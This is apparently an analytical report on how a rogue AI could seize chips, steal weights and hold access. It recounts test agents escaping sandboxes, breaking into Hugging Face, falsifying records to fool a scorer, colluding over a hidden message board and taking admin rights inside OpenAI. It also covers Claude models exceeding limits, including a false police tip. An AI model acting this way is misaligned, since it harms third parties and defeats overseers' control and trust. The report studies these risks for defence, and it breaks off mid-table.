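The age of the weights matters less to an AI that has copied its own. A newer open model might be more capable and cheaper to run, but the AI could not be sure the newer model would pursue the same goals. The AI might keep a copy of itself in charge and give the newer model narrow tasks. It could also train its own copy further, but it would no longer get the developer's improvements, and the people trying to stop it would be using newer models.

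### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Discussions of weight security now often use terms from RAND's 2024 report, which lists 38 ways to steal weights, including stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribed employees and physical break-ins. The team interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and looked for a real attack of each kind. If it found no public example, it kept the route only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several said that such attacks had happened in secret.

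The report also defines five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
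| 4 | A leading state's standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The scores for whether each attacker could use each route are rough averages, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

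A rogue AI does not clearly match any one level in this table. The 5,600 agents that could do long jobs on 500 seized chips would outnumber even the attackers at level 5, but they would all have the same gaps in their skills, and none could physically enter a building. An AI that worked inside the developer's own network would be more like an insider, since it would start with some of the access that an outside attacker has to gain.

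### What developers were doing in 2026

AI companies have adopted similar scales that require stronger protection for more capable models. Google DeepMind tied its recommended protection to RAND's levels in the 2025 version of its safety framework. Anthropic announced in spring 2025 that it would add protections if a model could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons, or could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. In May 2025 it began applying its stronger standard, which aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not a state that specifically targeted the company.

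Even a model's developer may not know at first where every copy is. In July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to quickly restrict the family of research models mainly responsible. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving them and locked down their weights, according to its technical report on the incident. Six days later it shut down another version it had found still in light use.

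OpenAI moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers had kept them, and began encrypting them again with new keys. OpenAI (2026) said in a public update on 28 July that researchers no longer had access to the model. New keys keep out anyone who has obtained an old one, but they don't protect a copy that somebody has already decrypted and moved elsewhere. The company did not describe the lockdown as a response to any theft of weights. In August it promised tighter control over access to weights throughout its research systems.

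Anthropic delayed training its next model, partly to protect the weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that pretraining, the first stage, would begin in January instead of November. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had already told investors, in its filing for a stock market listing, that it had delayed training to improve its safeguards against theft of weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

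Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei said that AI was finding flaws on a similar scale across the industry. The 18,000 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many could have helped someone reach the weights. But it suggests that a careful, well-funded company had many weaknesses it did not know about, and that an intruder with a capable model might have found some of them first.

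Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a rival stole the weights, the victim could lose a lead of that size overnight. The delay would then set the company back less than the theft it prevented, if the new safeguards worked.

The security of a developer's weights also depends on the companies whose data centres it uses. An intruder in a cloud's hypervisor, or a senior employee of the cloud company, might be able to copy the weights from a server's memory without passing any of the developer's own defences. Anthropic's policy has required the company to document how its models meet its security standard when they are on a partner's machines.

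Outsiders can seldom tell which of RAND's levels a company has reached, because companies publish few details that an attacker could use. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require this of frontier companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that US defence and intelligence agencies and the government's AI testing centre agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Companies would then have a common standard that outsiders could check them against.

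### What can leak without the weights

An intruder can take much of what makes a frontier model good by stealing the ideas behind it, without copying a terabyte of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. From 2012 to 2023, such ideas halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of progress lets the same chips do the work of nearly three times as many.

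A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its ideas are in code, documents, messages and employees' heads. A 1-megabyte description of an idea would cross a 10-megabit-per-second connection in less than a second, while the trillion-parameter model would take 9 days. Limits on outgoing data are therefore almost useless for protecting ideas. In early 2023 an intruder read OpenAI employees' discussions of new technology on an internal forum, apparently without reaching the systems where the company built its models.

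Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways ideas could leak. Many involve no hacking, and the experts they consulted thought even the least capable attackers could often succeed by exploiting people. An employee might say too much at a conference or leave a screen visible. Anthropic's 2024 plan to sweep its offices for hidden devices addressed one such risk.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing the work so that few people and machines have all the information. This hinders research, because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other. At the two highest of the report's five levels for protecting ideas, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, vet staff to government standards, and work in shielded rooms. A company could reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas.

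A rogue AI that had worked on the developer's research could be well placed to steal ideas, because it might already have read the code. But a small rogue AI would have less use for these ideas than for weights, because most of them help train a better model, which takes far more than 500 chips. It might use a few to run or adapt an open model more efficiently. A rival company or a government with a large data centre could use many more, so a rogue AI might gain most by selling or trading them.

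An intruder with stolen keys could also get some of a closed model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training an open model on them. The result would usually be weaker than the original, and the AI company might notice the many requests. But the intruder could choose an open model small enough to run on the chips it had, and would keep the trained model after the company cancelled the keys.

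## Have AI systems already gained access of this kind?

AI agents have already gained administrator rights over parts of two companies' systems without anyone asking them to. People chose the targets in the ARTEX campaigns, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face on their own. Agents under test also took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they made little use of the systems they could access.

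### From a test to Hugging Face's servers

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents worked in closed environments and got any extra software they needed from an internal package service. OpenAI had switched off some of its product safeguards to find out the most that the models could do.

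Many test workloads used the same credential for the package service. According to OpenAI, agents used that credential to gain administrator rights over the service on 26 June. They kept those rights until 5 July, when OpenAI took the service offline after the agents' traffic made it fail. OpenAI removed the shared credential, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face came after the credential was removed, so the credential does not explain it.

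The agents then escaped their closed environments through previously unknown flaws, and some falsified small parts of their own records while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer.

By 8 July the agents were on the internet. On 9 July they entered the Modal customer's software and began using it as a base. The next day an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials left in a public dataset. All 14 allowed changes to the users' accounts, and the agent shared them with the other agents.

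These credentials gave the agents no power over Hugging Face itself. But on 11 July agents used them, together with unknown flaws in the hub's software, to get credentials belonging to one of its production servers. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a production server for the first time. In under 13 hours, the agents went from one server process to administrative access across several clusters. In one cluster they had read-only access equivalent to an administrator's. In another they started their own program with access to the underlying machine.

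The agents eventually ran code on 41 production servers and had full control of at least one machine. They collected keys to Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system, and dozens of keys to outside services. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

The agents might have been able to do much more damage, because an intruder who could alter the hub's models might reach a very large number of users. They proposed a change to one of the company's private programs, but nobody merged or released it. OpenAI does not mention any altered models in its account. The agents mostly sought data from tests like the one they were taking, including a private 731-megabyte file.

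### Jumps and patient searching

| Date | What the agents gained | What gave it to them | Jump or accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Administrator rights over OpenAI's package service | A credential that many workloads shared | Jump |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face user accounts | A search of public data | Accumulation |
| 11 July | Credentials of a production server | A previously unknown flaw | Jump |
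| 11 to 13 July | Commands on 41 production servers | The same attack, repeated | Accumulation |
| 11 to 12 July | Administrative access across several clusters | Credentials found on one server | Jump |
| 12 to 13 July | Four private repositories and keys to other services | Searches using the new access | Accumulation |
| 19 July | Administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | Signing material left by earlier agents, among other things | Jump |

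Most of the gains came from the jumps, which probably took little of the work. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's report and gets 17,613 actions, or about 3,500 a day from 9 to 13 July. Human intruders also try many things before one works, but few groups could keep up that pace around the clock.

The agents spread from one server to 41 in less than two and a half days. That is about 5.4 doublings, or one every ten or eleven hours at the slowest, a little faster than in the Barracuda case. The servers did the same job and had the same flaw, so an attack that worked on one could work on the next. The agents would have stopped spreading this way once they ran out of similar servers.

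The agents also made almost no use of the servers for computing power. The 41 servers processed datasets, and the agents used them to find credentials and files. The agents' own models kept running on OpenAI's chips, so they had only partly escaped. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Nobody has explained why. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

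### How 700 agents joined in

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board that other agents had set up. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

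Through the board, one agent's discovery could help all the others. A single agent found the 14 user credentials and later worked out how to get credentials from a production server. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to work on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

Agents also gave each other work. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In effect, the agents had become a fleet with a shared source of instructions, although no outsider had compromised it. METR thinks the agents together reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

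Some of the agents got in each other's way, and some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Another agent recognised that it should not harm an outside company and paused, but it went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO", as if that agent had the authority to approve the attack. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. An intruder able to post on such a board might therefore direct many agents without stealing any of their credentials.

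### Administrator rights inside OpenAI

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company treats this as a separate chain of events that did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

From 9 July an agent tried to plant its own software in the package service under a trusted name, and it succeeded. Any workload that requested the trusted software could then have received the agent's version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The SolarWinds attack also relied on a source that other machines trusted.

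On 19 July agents gained administrator rights over the research cluster that supported OpenAI's test environments. Some of them ran a different unreleased model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They found signing material that agents running the other model had left behind six days earlier, and used it to make themselves administrators of the package service again.

The agents could also read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The agents used some of this access to create public entry points into OpenAI's cloud, which might have exposed part of its test infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI said that customer data and its products were unaffected, and it has not reported any theft of model weights.

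The intrusion at OpenAI could have been more valuable to a rogue AI than the one at Hugging Face, whose servers held other people's models and data. OpenAI uses its research systems to develop models that nobody can download. However, the agents had administrator rights over only one cluster there, which did not necessarily give them access to the servers that held weights.

### What the agents were after

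The agents were trying to succeed at ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198.

OpenAI's technical report says the agents were looking for solutions they could copy, while METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already worked out their flags by a shortcut but believed the scorer would reject any flag not found in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags at once, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

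Neither report suggests that the agents were trying to acquire chips or keep themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, and several crashed their own runs while collecting information for the group, which an agent concerned with its own survival would be unlikely to do.

But some agents also stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might later help the group. A rogue AI with more ambitious goals would seek many of the same things. The July agents' motive probably limited how they used the access more than how much they could get.

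The original test ran with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated it with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. A hundredfold reduction in the 700 attackers would leave seven. Seven might still have been enough, since one agent made two of the most important discoveries, but they might never have found each other, and much of what the group achieved depended on its size.

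### What outside investigators could see

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the takeover of the research cluster on 19 July. The agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response.

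They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Some readers thought these limits were surprisingly tight for an independent investigation. Others pointed out that OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice, with more data each time. METR praised the company's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. It also acknowledged that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its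 conclusions.

The researchers had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, most of them far too long for a person to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught the model doing the reading making mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

There is good independent evidence of how the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July, but the independent evidence of what they gained is much weaker. Only OpenAI has reported the 956 secrets and the takeover of the research cluster. Hugging Face, the victim of the other intrusion, gave its own account. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the detail of that account with how little OpenAI had published by late July. OpenAI's full technical report followed four weeks later.

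According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants outside investigators to have broad access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. METR has recorded 44 incidents at large AI companies in which agents did things their users did not want, escaped from tests or made up results.

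### Smaller cases at Anthropic

Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have both reported cases in which their models, like OpenAI's, attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner and ran Claude without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

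Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of Claude's work and found no other case as serious. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and kept only 9.2 million records, about 2% of the total. In most of the rest, Claude probably had no chance to reach an outside system, so a rate of four in 481 million would understate how often such cases occur when it does have the chance.

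A Claude agent under test also published a software package on a public site, and the package ran on only 15 real systems. But the agent reached all of them with one upload, without having to break into each separately. The tampered versions of LiteLLM probably reached far more systems through the same kind of channel, because people already knew and trusted the name.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, which the company considers much less severe. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. One model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and ran commands on it to finish its calculations. Another used access tokens to get public data that normally costs money. A third, working through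 example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam.

Each of these actions reached only one server, database or form, so none of them multiplied what the model could do. But in most of the cases Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, as the OpenAI agents did in the July incident when they could not solve their tasks. A model that behaves like this can break into a system without any plan to gain power, if its task seems to require the break-in.

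### The UK test of December 2026

Other people's mistakes, such as the exposed credentials, helped the July agents a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested newer models against a network that its designers had tried to secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help.

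The network, called Zero Energy, imitates that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate sections for office work, management and research. AISI did not deliberately add a way in. The model had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section. This control would give an intruder authority over a group of machines at once, much as a control plane does on a larger scale.

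| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail some runs despite its twelve successes in a row. If its true success rate were p, the chance of twelve successes would be p¹², which falls below 5% when p is under about 78%. A success rate of 80% or 90% under the test's conditions would therefore also fit the result.

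The test conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network's computers ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system monitored or responded to alarms. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge, although they started with no login credentials.

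Active defenders might have made the biggest difference. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a security team plenty of time to notice something. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but said it did not prove that a model could evade a capable team or reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

The network was also small and had no cloud services, so the test provides little direct evidence about an attack on a large cloud's control plane. It is mainly useful for showing how quickly the models are improving. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In April a model had only just beaten AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

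GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet its copies ran code on a Hugging Face production server and copied private data there. They had help from the message board, and one of them reproduced an attack that another model's agents had already found. A model that cannot get into a hardened network alone may still be dangerous in a large group, or against a target left partly open.

Attempts cost little enough that an intruder could run many of them on stolen inference. The thief who took METR's key used about $28,600 of inference a day, enough for about 170 attempts at the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra. But that key worked only for models available to ordinary customers, which normally have the safeguards that AISI turned off.

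## How long could the gains be held?

AISI's test measured how quickly a model could take control of a network, but not how long the model could keep control once the owner tried to take the network back. That depends partly on what the intruder has gained and partly on how soon the owner notices and acts.

### What an owner can take back

An owner can end an intruder's use of anything that still depends on the owner's systems by shutting down seized machines, closing accounts and cancelling an agent's permissions. It cannot recover copies of weights or data on somebody else's disk, or money in a wallet that nobody can freeze, at least until the thief tries to spend that money.

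Sometimes only a third party can undo the intruder's gain. Tether and Circle froze 45% of the money stolen from Binance, which Binance could not have done itself. Similarly, a copied password becomes worthless when the account's owner replaces it. If an intruder copies 2,000 passwords that customers have stored in a cloud, the cloud provider may be able to do little more than ask the customers to replace them.

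Taking back chips does not undo the work already done on them. An intruder that loses 500 chips after three days can keep the passwords its agents found, the money they made and any small model they trained, if it stored them elsewhere.

### The steps of recovery

The owner has to notice the intrusion and find out how far it extends, then revoke any credentials the intruder may have and rebuild the machines it entered. If that fails or takes too long, the owner can cut off the network or the power.

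Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company responded to the July incident. It closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their programs and rebuilt the affected machines. It replaced the credentials it knew they had taken, then began replacing others as a precaution. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

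Finding the extent of an intrusion can be slow when the intruder has taken thousands of actions. Hugging Face used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first had safeguards that blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

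An owner also has to decide when to start revoking credentials. If it revokes the first stolen credential it finds, the intruder may realise it has been detected and switch to others that the owner has not found. If the owner waits until it has a full list, the intruder has more time to copy data.

An intruder with administrator rights can delay most of these steps, because it has many of the same powers as the staff trying to remove it. It could alter logs, as the DigiNotar intruder did, or create spare accounts in case the owner closes the first ones. It could also lock staff out or destroy the backups needed to rebuild. Criminals already do some of this. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that ransomware groups now routinely attack backups, identity services and the management layer for virtual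 machines. Their victims then have to pay or rebuild.

An intruder would find it much harder to stop someone in the data centre from turning off the power by hand. But cutting the power also stops customers' work, erases any evidence in the machines' memory, and doesn't affect copies or accounts elsewhere.

### How quickly owners have acted

Seven of the earlier cases have dates clear enough to separate how long the owner took to notice the intrusion from how long the intrusion lasted after that.

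| Case | First known access to notice | Notice to end of main access | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | 32 days | 44 days | Revoking the last false certificates |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | 31 days | 9 days | Invalidating the signing key |
| UNC6426, 2025 | 3 days | Soon afterwards | Removing the intruder's access |
| European Commission, 2026 | 5 days | 1 day | Cancelling the intruders' access |
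| OpenAI's package service, June 2026 | 1 day | 8 days | Taking the service offline |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 2 days | Less than a day | Shutting out the agents |
| OpenAI's research cluster, July 2026 | Less than a day | About a day | Stopping the tests and removing footholds |

Some other cases have only one clear figure each. The Drift tokens worked for 12 days after the intruders began copying records, and the thief used METR's key for about three weeks. The SolarWinds intruders spied through the update for almost nine months. Rackspace learned of the Spot intrusion only after the intruders' last known access.

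DigiNotar and OpenAI both took longer to act on the problem than to notice it. DigiNotar thought it had solved the problem but had missed a certificate. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Incident-response managers still did not grasp the importance of the message board when the company took the package service offline on 5 July.

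Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called OpenAI's failure to add more monitoring at that point "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI had good reason to watch the package service closely, because the agents had already shown that they could take it over, though Williams was judging with hindsight.

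Mandiant, which has data on many more intrusions, found that intruders in its 2025 investigations had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had got jobs as remote IT workers. Intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, mostly on network equipment that ordinary security software does not cover. Companies that delete their logs after 90 days, a common practice, often could not tell how those intruders had got in.

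These figures cover only organisations that called Mandiant, and they exclude intrusions that nobody has noticed. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 to the number of long, well-hidden intrusions among its cases, so detection may not have slowed in general. Extortionists also shorten the median because they have to announce themselves to get paid. A rogue AI would have no reason to do that, so 122 days may be a better guide if it only wanted to copy files. If it ran thousands of agents on seized chips, the chips' owner would probably notice much sooner.

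Stolen credentials can stay valid much longer than intrusions last. In 2025 GitGuardian reported that about 70% of the working credentials it had found in public code in 2022 were still valid. Its scanners can test only certain kinds of credential, and many of the credentials that still work may belong to forgotten projects with nothing valuable in them. Owners are also more likely to replace a credential once a thief runs up a large bill. The finding suggests that a thief who used stolen credentials sparingly could keep using some of them for years.

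### Could agents hold out against an AI company?

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start and maintain a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used and monitored them.

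METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

One reason was that the agents' skills were uneven. They could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a hidden deployment would need.

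METR also found that the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a company that monitored this reasoning would probably see a plan to hide. A METR researcher tested this by working inside Anthropic for some weeks and playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thought current models would find it very hard to defeat such monitoring.

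The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to complete them or appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

The July incident broadly fits METR's judgement. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, but for most of that time nobody seriously tried to stop them. Once OpenAI did, it acted quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff shut down six programs the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. The company also had to rebuild the whole research cluster. The agents had made little effort to hide from human investigators, and a similar group that tried to hide might have taken much longer to remove.

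METR does not appear to have formally revised its judgement, but it warned from the start that sturdier rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. At the end of August, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took part in the investigation of the July incident, gave a more specific forecast in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), as a personal view rather than METR's. Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

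Cotra was struck by how much more the July agents had attempted than earlier agents, which had mostly cheated alone. The July agents had falsified entries to fool the test's scorer, and these turned up in about 7% of the investigators' records. Agents that wanted to mislead human investigators could try something similar. Cotra also described how a rogue deployment might become harder to remove over time. It could recruit each new, more capable model and weaken the company's monitoring, while the company kept paying for the chips.

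The models METR assessed in early 2026 are already old. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in November METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The companies' defences have improved too. OpenAI now isolates its internal models more strictly, encrypts saved versions and monitors everything its agents do, including their reasoning, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The monitoring may matter most, because much of METR's confidence came from companies' ability to read their agents' reasoning.

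The owner of a seized GPU cloud would not normally be able to read the rogue AI's reasoning. If the model still ran on its developer's servers, only the developer could read that reasoning. If it ran on the seized chips, the cloud's staff would have to recover the reasoning from machines the AI controlled. METR's judgement therefore applies less well to a break-in at a company other than the AI's developer.

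### Would the owner switch it off?

A large seizure is easy to notice, and the seized resources usually have a single owner who can end it. Closing only the management tools, as Rackspace and Acquia did, would not interrupt customers' existing work.

But if the owner could not tell the intruder's programs from its customers', it might have to shut down both. OpenAI's staff let the agents' test continue after the first alert, even though stopping it would have interrupted only research. A cloud provider that runs services for hospitals or banks would have far stronger reasons to wait until it was sure before shutting anything down.

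Governments may also ask companies to delay a fix. In 2011 Microsoft prepared an update that would make its software reject all of DigiNotar's certificates, but held it back in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's request, because many government services used those certificates and would have stopped working. By then the intruder could almost certainly no longer impersonate websites, so the delay probably did little harm. A week's delay could matter a great deal if a rogue AI were still inside the system.

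IANS recommends that companies decide in advance which agent behaviour counts as an incident and how staff should respond. A cloud provider could do the same for intrusions, and agree with its most important customers on how long their services can be down. On-call staff would then have less to decide during an emergency, when they know least about what is happening.

Even a fast shutdown may come too late to prevent further break-ins. Kutscher reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools as it enters. A rogue AI could likewise start copying credentials for other systems as soon as it got in.

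The signing material that some of the July agents left behind at OpenAI had a similar effect, though the agents may not have intended this. Other agents later found the material and could use it to create new credentials whenever they wanted, so no program had to keep running in the meantime.

### From three days to lasting access

Suppose a rogue AI takes over part of a GPU cloud and uses 500 chips for three days, or 1,500 chip-days. It also copies 2,000 credentials that customers stored there. The owner then locks it out and takes back every chip.

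Suppose also that 5% of the credentials open machines with AI chips at other companies, and that the AI can use four chips at each. It then has footholds at 100 other companies and 400 chips in total, almost as many as it lost. Four chips are enough to run a smaller open model. The cloud company can warn the 100 companies but cannot lock the AI out of their systems.

The AI will lose these footholds one by one as their owners notice. Whether its access lasts depends on how many new footholds each one leads to before it disappears:

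R = new footholds found per day from each × average days each lasts

If R is below 1, the intruder loses footholds faster than it replaces them, and its access eventually ends. The total number it ever holds is

total = starting footholds ÷ (1 − R)

If R is above 1, the number of footholds grows until the intruder runs out of systems it can enter. The table assumes that each foothold leads to 0.05 new ones a day, or one every 20 days.

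| Average days each foothold lasts | R | Total footholds | Chip-days after the lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 111 | 900 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 182 | 6,500 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 333 | 18,700 |
| 20 | 1 | No fixed limit | About 400 a day, indefinitely |
| 30 | 1.5 | Grows | Grows |

These inputs are illustrative, except for the 14 days, which matches Mandiant's median time to detection. At 14 days, the AI would get more than 12 times as much computing power from the small footholds as from the original seizure, even though it would eventually lose them all. At two days, it would get less from the footholds than from the seizure.

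The number of credentials copied matters less than the assumed value of R. Doubling the number copied would double the chip-days in the first three rows, but the footholds would still run out. Defenders can lower R by finding footholds sooner or by leaving fewer credentials where an intruder can copy them.

Because R depends on the average, a few long-lasting footholds can change the result. If 95 of the 100 footholds lasted 10 days and the other five lasted 400, like the BRICKSTORM intrusions, the average would be 29.5 days and R would be almost 1.5. Those five would account for about two-thirds of the new footholds. A few owners who were slow to clean up would therefore put other owners at risk, including those who cleaned up quickly.

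The formula treats all footholds as equally productive and assumes that the AI keeps finding new targets at the same rate. It would probably attack the easiest targets first, so R would fall. Investigators who found one foothold could also look for the same signs elsewhere, as they did after DigiNotar, and remove many at once. But the AI could use some of its chips to search harder for targets, which would raise R.

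The cloud company can help most in the first few days, when it may be the only one that knows which customers are at risk. Fireworks warned Uber after two days but Notion only after nine. If the owners in the example took nine days instead of two to remove each foothold, the intruder would get about seven times as many chip-days.

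## How do these targets compare with each other and with past ones?

The table compares what an intruder could gain from each target on six points, because the gains are too different to rank by a single number. For example, an intruder may still have the passwords it stole after losing the chips it seized, or may steal weights but have nothing to run them on. In the table, O means observed in a real case, E means estimated or inferred, and U means unknown.

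| Target | What is gained | Reach | Usable share | Holding time | Can the owner take it back? | What else the intruder needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
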